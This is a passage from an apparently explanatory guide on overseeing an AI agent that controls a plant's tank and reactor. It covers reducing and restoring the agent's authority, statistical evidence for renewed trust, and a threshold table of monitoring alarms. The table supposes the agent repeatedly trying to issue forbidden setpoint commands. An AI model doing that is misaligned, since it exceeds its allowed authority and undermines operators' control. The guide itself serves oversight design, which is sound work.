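An agent with reduced authority often continues to manage the tank but only recommends changes to the reactor. Manufacturing Today recommends reducing authority automatically when data quality, production conditions or the model's behaviour change. AWS recommends automatic rollback as the default when a new version of an agent breaches a quality threshold after release.

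Stopping an agent at every alarm can interrupt runs that would have succeeded. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, it would have cut the share of tasks solved from 80% to 72%. When they reran 70 failed tasks and let a stronger model step in at the alarm, it intervened in 38 and the system solved 23, though some of those successes may have come simply from trying again. For a plant, this probably means handing control to an operator or the conventional controls where possible, so that an alarm doesn't stop production.

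A person should always decide whether to restore an agent's authority. The owner first needs to know what caused the problem and confirm that the repaired agent handles the fault that exposed it. PIC/S's draft requires the company to consider retesting after any change to the model, the system or the process, and to justify a decision not to retest.

The amount of further evidence should depend on the action. For the tank, reviewers could check 200 proposals without knowing the agent's confidence. If they found nine errors or fewer, they could be 95% confident that the error rate is below 8%. An agent that had returned to its usual 4% would still fail this test about three times in ten, so a single failed test would justify a longer one before abandoning the repair.

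Few plants will want to wait 200 days for an agent to make 1,200 error-free proposals for large reactor changes, but operators can keep approving those changes until then. Manufacturing Today recommends extending authority by type of decision, so the agent's success with the tank shouldn't shorten the wait for reactor changes.

### A threshold table for the example agent

The table combines these responses for the example agent. Its owner is the production engineer for the unit. The limits on reversals and setpoint movement come from the earlier worked examples, and the other levels are illustrative. Before using a table like this, a plant should run all the thresholds together while the agent has no authority, to check that the total number of alarms fits the review budget.

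| Indicator | Level | Response | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature near its limit | Warning: more than 30 minutes a day above 126 °C, twice in a week | Review the agent's reactor decisions within two working days | Owner |
| Reactor temperature at its limit | Action: 130 °C | Interlock acts; suspend the agent and restore the temperature | Shift operator, then owner and process-safety engineer |
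| Single reactor setpoint change | More than 0.5 °C | Hold until approved; use the safe default if nobody answers | Shift operator |
| Total reactor setpoint movement | Range over 2 °C or total movement over 6 °C in 8 hours, or over 3 °C from the last approved setpoint | Hold further changes until approved | Shift operator |
| Catalyst dose | Every dose | Calculate and add the dose without the agent | Shift operator |
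| Reactor temperature sensors | Disagreement of more than 2 °C | Return the reactor to conventional control and check the sensors | Shift operator |
| Reversed adjustments | Warning: CUSUM total reaches 10. Action: 17 in a day | Warning: check a larger sample. Action: agent only recommends until the owner finds the cause | Owner |
| Refused commands | Three attempts at the same forbidden value in a shift | Agent only recommends that type of action | Owner |
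| Requests for review | More than 20 a day for three days | Find the cause; add reviewers or reduce the agent's authority | Owner |
| Agent's model | Any reported version change, or more changed responses in the nightly replay than repeated runs normally produce | Agent only recommends until it passes a full replay | Controls engineer, then owner |
| Reviewers' catch rate | Fewer than 28 of 40 planted errors caught in a month | Cut the review load and recalculate the cost thresholds | Operations manager |
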